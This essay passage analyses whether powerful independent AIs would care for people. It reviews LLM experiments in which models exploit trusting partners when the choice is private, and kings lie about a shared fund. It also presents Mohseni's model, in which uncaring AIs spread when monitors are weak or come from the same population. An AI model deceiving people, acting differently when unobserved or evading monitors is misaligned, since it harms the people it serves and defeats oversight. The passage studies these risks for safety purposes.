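Governments can also stop needing their people, at least as taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that a ruler funded by oil doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed Ross's finding in 2011, after studying countries over much longer periods and finding no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Norway has stayed democratic since it discovered oil in 1969, which shows that institutions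 can survive a windfall. But Norwegian voters can still remove their government, so the example doesn't show that a government with no need of its people would look after them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to whole societies. As Mohseni summarises the argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would remove that reliance. A state that needs healthy, educated workers has a reason to build schools and hospitals even if its rulers care about nobody. If machines did the work, only the rulers' concern or the citizens' remaining leverage would keep the schools open. The argument assumes only that good treatment of people depended on the need for them more than it appeared to, so it could hold even if nobody became crueller.

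The best evidence that concern can outlast need is that many societies support people who have never been able to contribute. In 1988 a federal court ruled that a New Hampshire school district did not have to educate Timothy W., a boy with profound disabilities, because he couldn't benefit from schooling. An appeals court reversed the decision the following year, holding that federal law entitled every disabled child to an education, however severe the disability. The district had no prospect of getting its money back. Legislators wrote the law, and taxpayers paid for it, at least partly because they thought such children mattered.

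But this kind of concern can fail, even within one society. In 1940 the German government began secretly killing disabled patients, whom its propaganda had presented as a burden on working people. Relatives and clergy protested, and Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon in August 1941. These protests led Hitler to order a halt that month. By then the programme had killed more than 70,000 people, and doctors went on killing patients less openly until the end of the war.

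These cases suggest that care can protect people who have nothing to offer if it is widespread among those with power, or if those who care can put pressure on the rest. A law protected Timothy W., and relatives and a bishop defended the German patients. Horses had owners who liked them, but no owner was responsible for horses in general. People facing an independent AI might have no such protector.

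### Language models with power over others

Researchers have had language models play many of the same games. Einwiller and colleagues asked eight models to act as dictators, using ten neutral wordings of the task, each repeated ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, which is far more generous than the human average. When they split it unequally, they tended to give away more than half, although one model, Qwen, was more often selfish.

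A model can split money equally without concern for anyone. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that it may have no interest in money, or may treat fairness as the safe answer. A variant of the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) could help separate these motives. The dictator has $100, and the recipient gets $4 for every dollar the dictator gives up. The fair choice is to give $20, which leaves both players with $80. A model with a habit of saying "half" would give $50, and one that cared about the recipient as much as itself would give all $100, because the recipient gains four times what the dictator gives up.

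Other studies vary whether anyone will learn what the model did. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as the first exchange between the AI and the town. They told the model either that future opponents would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public, compared with 3.9 points for models trained mainly to follow instructions. In private, the reasoning models sometimes cheated opponents with a perfect record more often than opponents with a slightly worse one. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the models exploit trusting partners when their reputation is safe.

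*CoopEval* (2026) found that, among the models it tested, reputation sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play with the same partner. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. And the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. An agent that understood its incentives and followed them would not play like this, so it is hard to infer from the results that the models either cared about their partners or were calculating their own advantage.

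Stronger models can also take advantage of weaker ones. In the bargaining games in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made proposals to the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and got an average payoff of 83.35, leaving its opponent at a clear disadvantage. The smaller model could reject offers, so this shows skill at bargaining but is weak evidence of how either model would treat someone who couldn't refuse.

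Borah comes closest to the situation of the town by varying power directly. In his adaptation of the human experiment with kings, four copies of a model shared a $120 fund for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120, so a group could take $60 a round indefinitely. A "boss" moved last but could take no more than the others, while a king could take everything that was left. In the harshest version, the king also announced the size of the fund and could lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the fund lasted all twelve rounds for six of them.

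| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by 72.7% with a king and by 87.3% with a king who could lie. Like GPT-4o, Gemini-3.1-Flash was an exception. Its funds always survived under an honest king, who took only about 15% of what the others left.

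Most of these kings served their own interests badly, so their collapse shows bad judgement as much as a lack of concern. Suppose the other three members take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all gets $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 gets $20, counting his share of what remains, and can do so twelve times for a total of $240. The models could generally work this out, since the six that Borah questioned on such choices answered at least 92% of the questions correctly, but many of their kings emptied the fund anyway.

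The more restrained kings are better evidence about care. In runs that lasted to the end, Borah found that the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took very little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last one. The fund grew back by itself, so the king never needed the other members, but he did need the fund until the last round. In that round, each extra $3 he took gained him 25 cents and cost the other three members $2.25 in total. A king who gave their payoffs more than a ninth of the weight he gave his own would have left that money in the fund. On this reading, the kings held back only while doing so earned them more money.

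Such results are weak evidence about an independent AI, whether they show generosity or selfishness. Small changes of wording can change how generous a model is. Gemini gave away much more when Einwiller and colleagues called the money "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin". In *Sparks of Rationality*, reasoning models gave more after the researchers induced sadness in them. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) told an older model, GPT-3.5, to play an altruistic or a selfish character, and its gifts changed to match. A model's choice may therefore reflect the part it thinks it is playing more than anything it wants.

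The models may also recognise the test. The dictator game is a famous experiment that probably appears many times in their training data, and in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the instructions for the game open with the words "Standard allocation experiment." A model might behave well in an experiment because it expects somebody to read the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had harmed outside organisations, so good conduct in a simple game does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

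The model also gains nothing from the dollars in these games, and its developers can retrain or retire it regardless of what it decides. An independent AI would be dividing resources it could use, and nobody could correct it afterwards. No experiment on current models reproduces both conditions.

### Whether caring AIs would last

Even if some AIs cared about people, those AIs might not remain common. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and each version may care a little more or less than the last. Mohseni asks what happens if the versions that keep more resources spread faster.

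In his model, caring AIs leave people a share *x* of the resources they control, and uncaring ones leave nothing. Monitors catch an uncaring AI with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Mohseni counts any such loss as a sanction, including a developer's decision to retire the AI and its customers' decision to leave it. A caring AI keeps 1 − *x*, and an uncaring one keeps 1 − σ*q* on average. Uncaring AIs therefore spread if

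**σ*q* < *x***.

Suppose caring AIs give people a fifth of their resources and keep 80%. Monitors catch 30% of uncaring AIs and take half of what each one has, so uncaring AIs lose 15% on average and keep 85%. If each kind multiplies in proportion to what it keeps, the ratio of uncaring to caring AIs rises by about 6% every round. Starting from 1% of the population, the uncaring AIs would be a majority after 76 rounds and make up about 81% after 100. No AI has to change its mind for this to happen. If the monitors caught half of the uncaring AIs instead, those AIs would lose 25% on average and die out.

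The more AIs give to people, the more protection they need against competitors that give nothing. Caring AIs that gave people only 2% of their own resources could keep up with those competitors if the expected sanction for giving nothing were just above 2%. If people could live well on that share, modest care would be easier to preserve than lavish care.

Several AIs that care about people might also leave the giving to each other. Each benefits when another provides for people, so those that care less give nothing until those that care more have given all they have. The ones that give then grow more slowly. Mohseni finds that if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, a single AI that cares too little can eventually reduce people's share until they are no better off than before AI, or worse off, even if another AI cares a great deal.

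He also simulates a period in which AIs become more capable and more independent. At the start, 80% of them care a great deal about people. If the mix of AIs stays fixed, it takes three quarters of the period for people to become worse off than they were before AI. With fast selection, it takes less than a third.

These results assume that keeping more resources makes an AI spread, which isn't necessarily true while people choose which AIs to copy. Mohseni notes that guided selection by developers is more like domestication than natural selection. A developer that discards every version that treats people badly imposes a very large sanction, if it can identify those versions. AIs may get better at hiding how they treat people as they become more capable.

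AI monitors could help detect uncaring AIs, but drawing the monitors from the same population adds another danger. Suppose that monitors would catch half of the uncaring AIs if every monitor cared, and that uncaring monitors catch none. When 10% of the population is uncaring, detection falls to 45% and the expected sanction to 0.225. That is more than the 0.2 that caring AIs give up, so the uncaring ones die out. When 30% are uncaring, detection falls to 35% and the expected sanction to 0.175, so the uncaring ones take over. The tipping point is 20%. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, while people still have enough leverage to insist on it.
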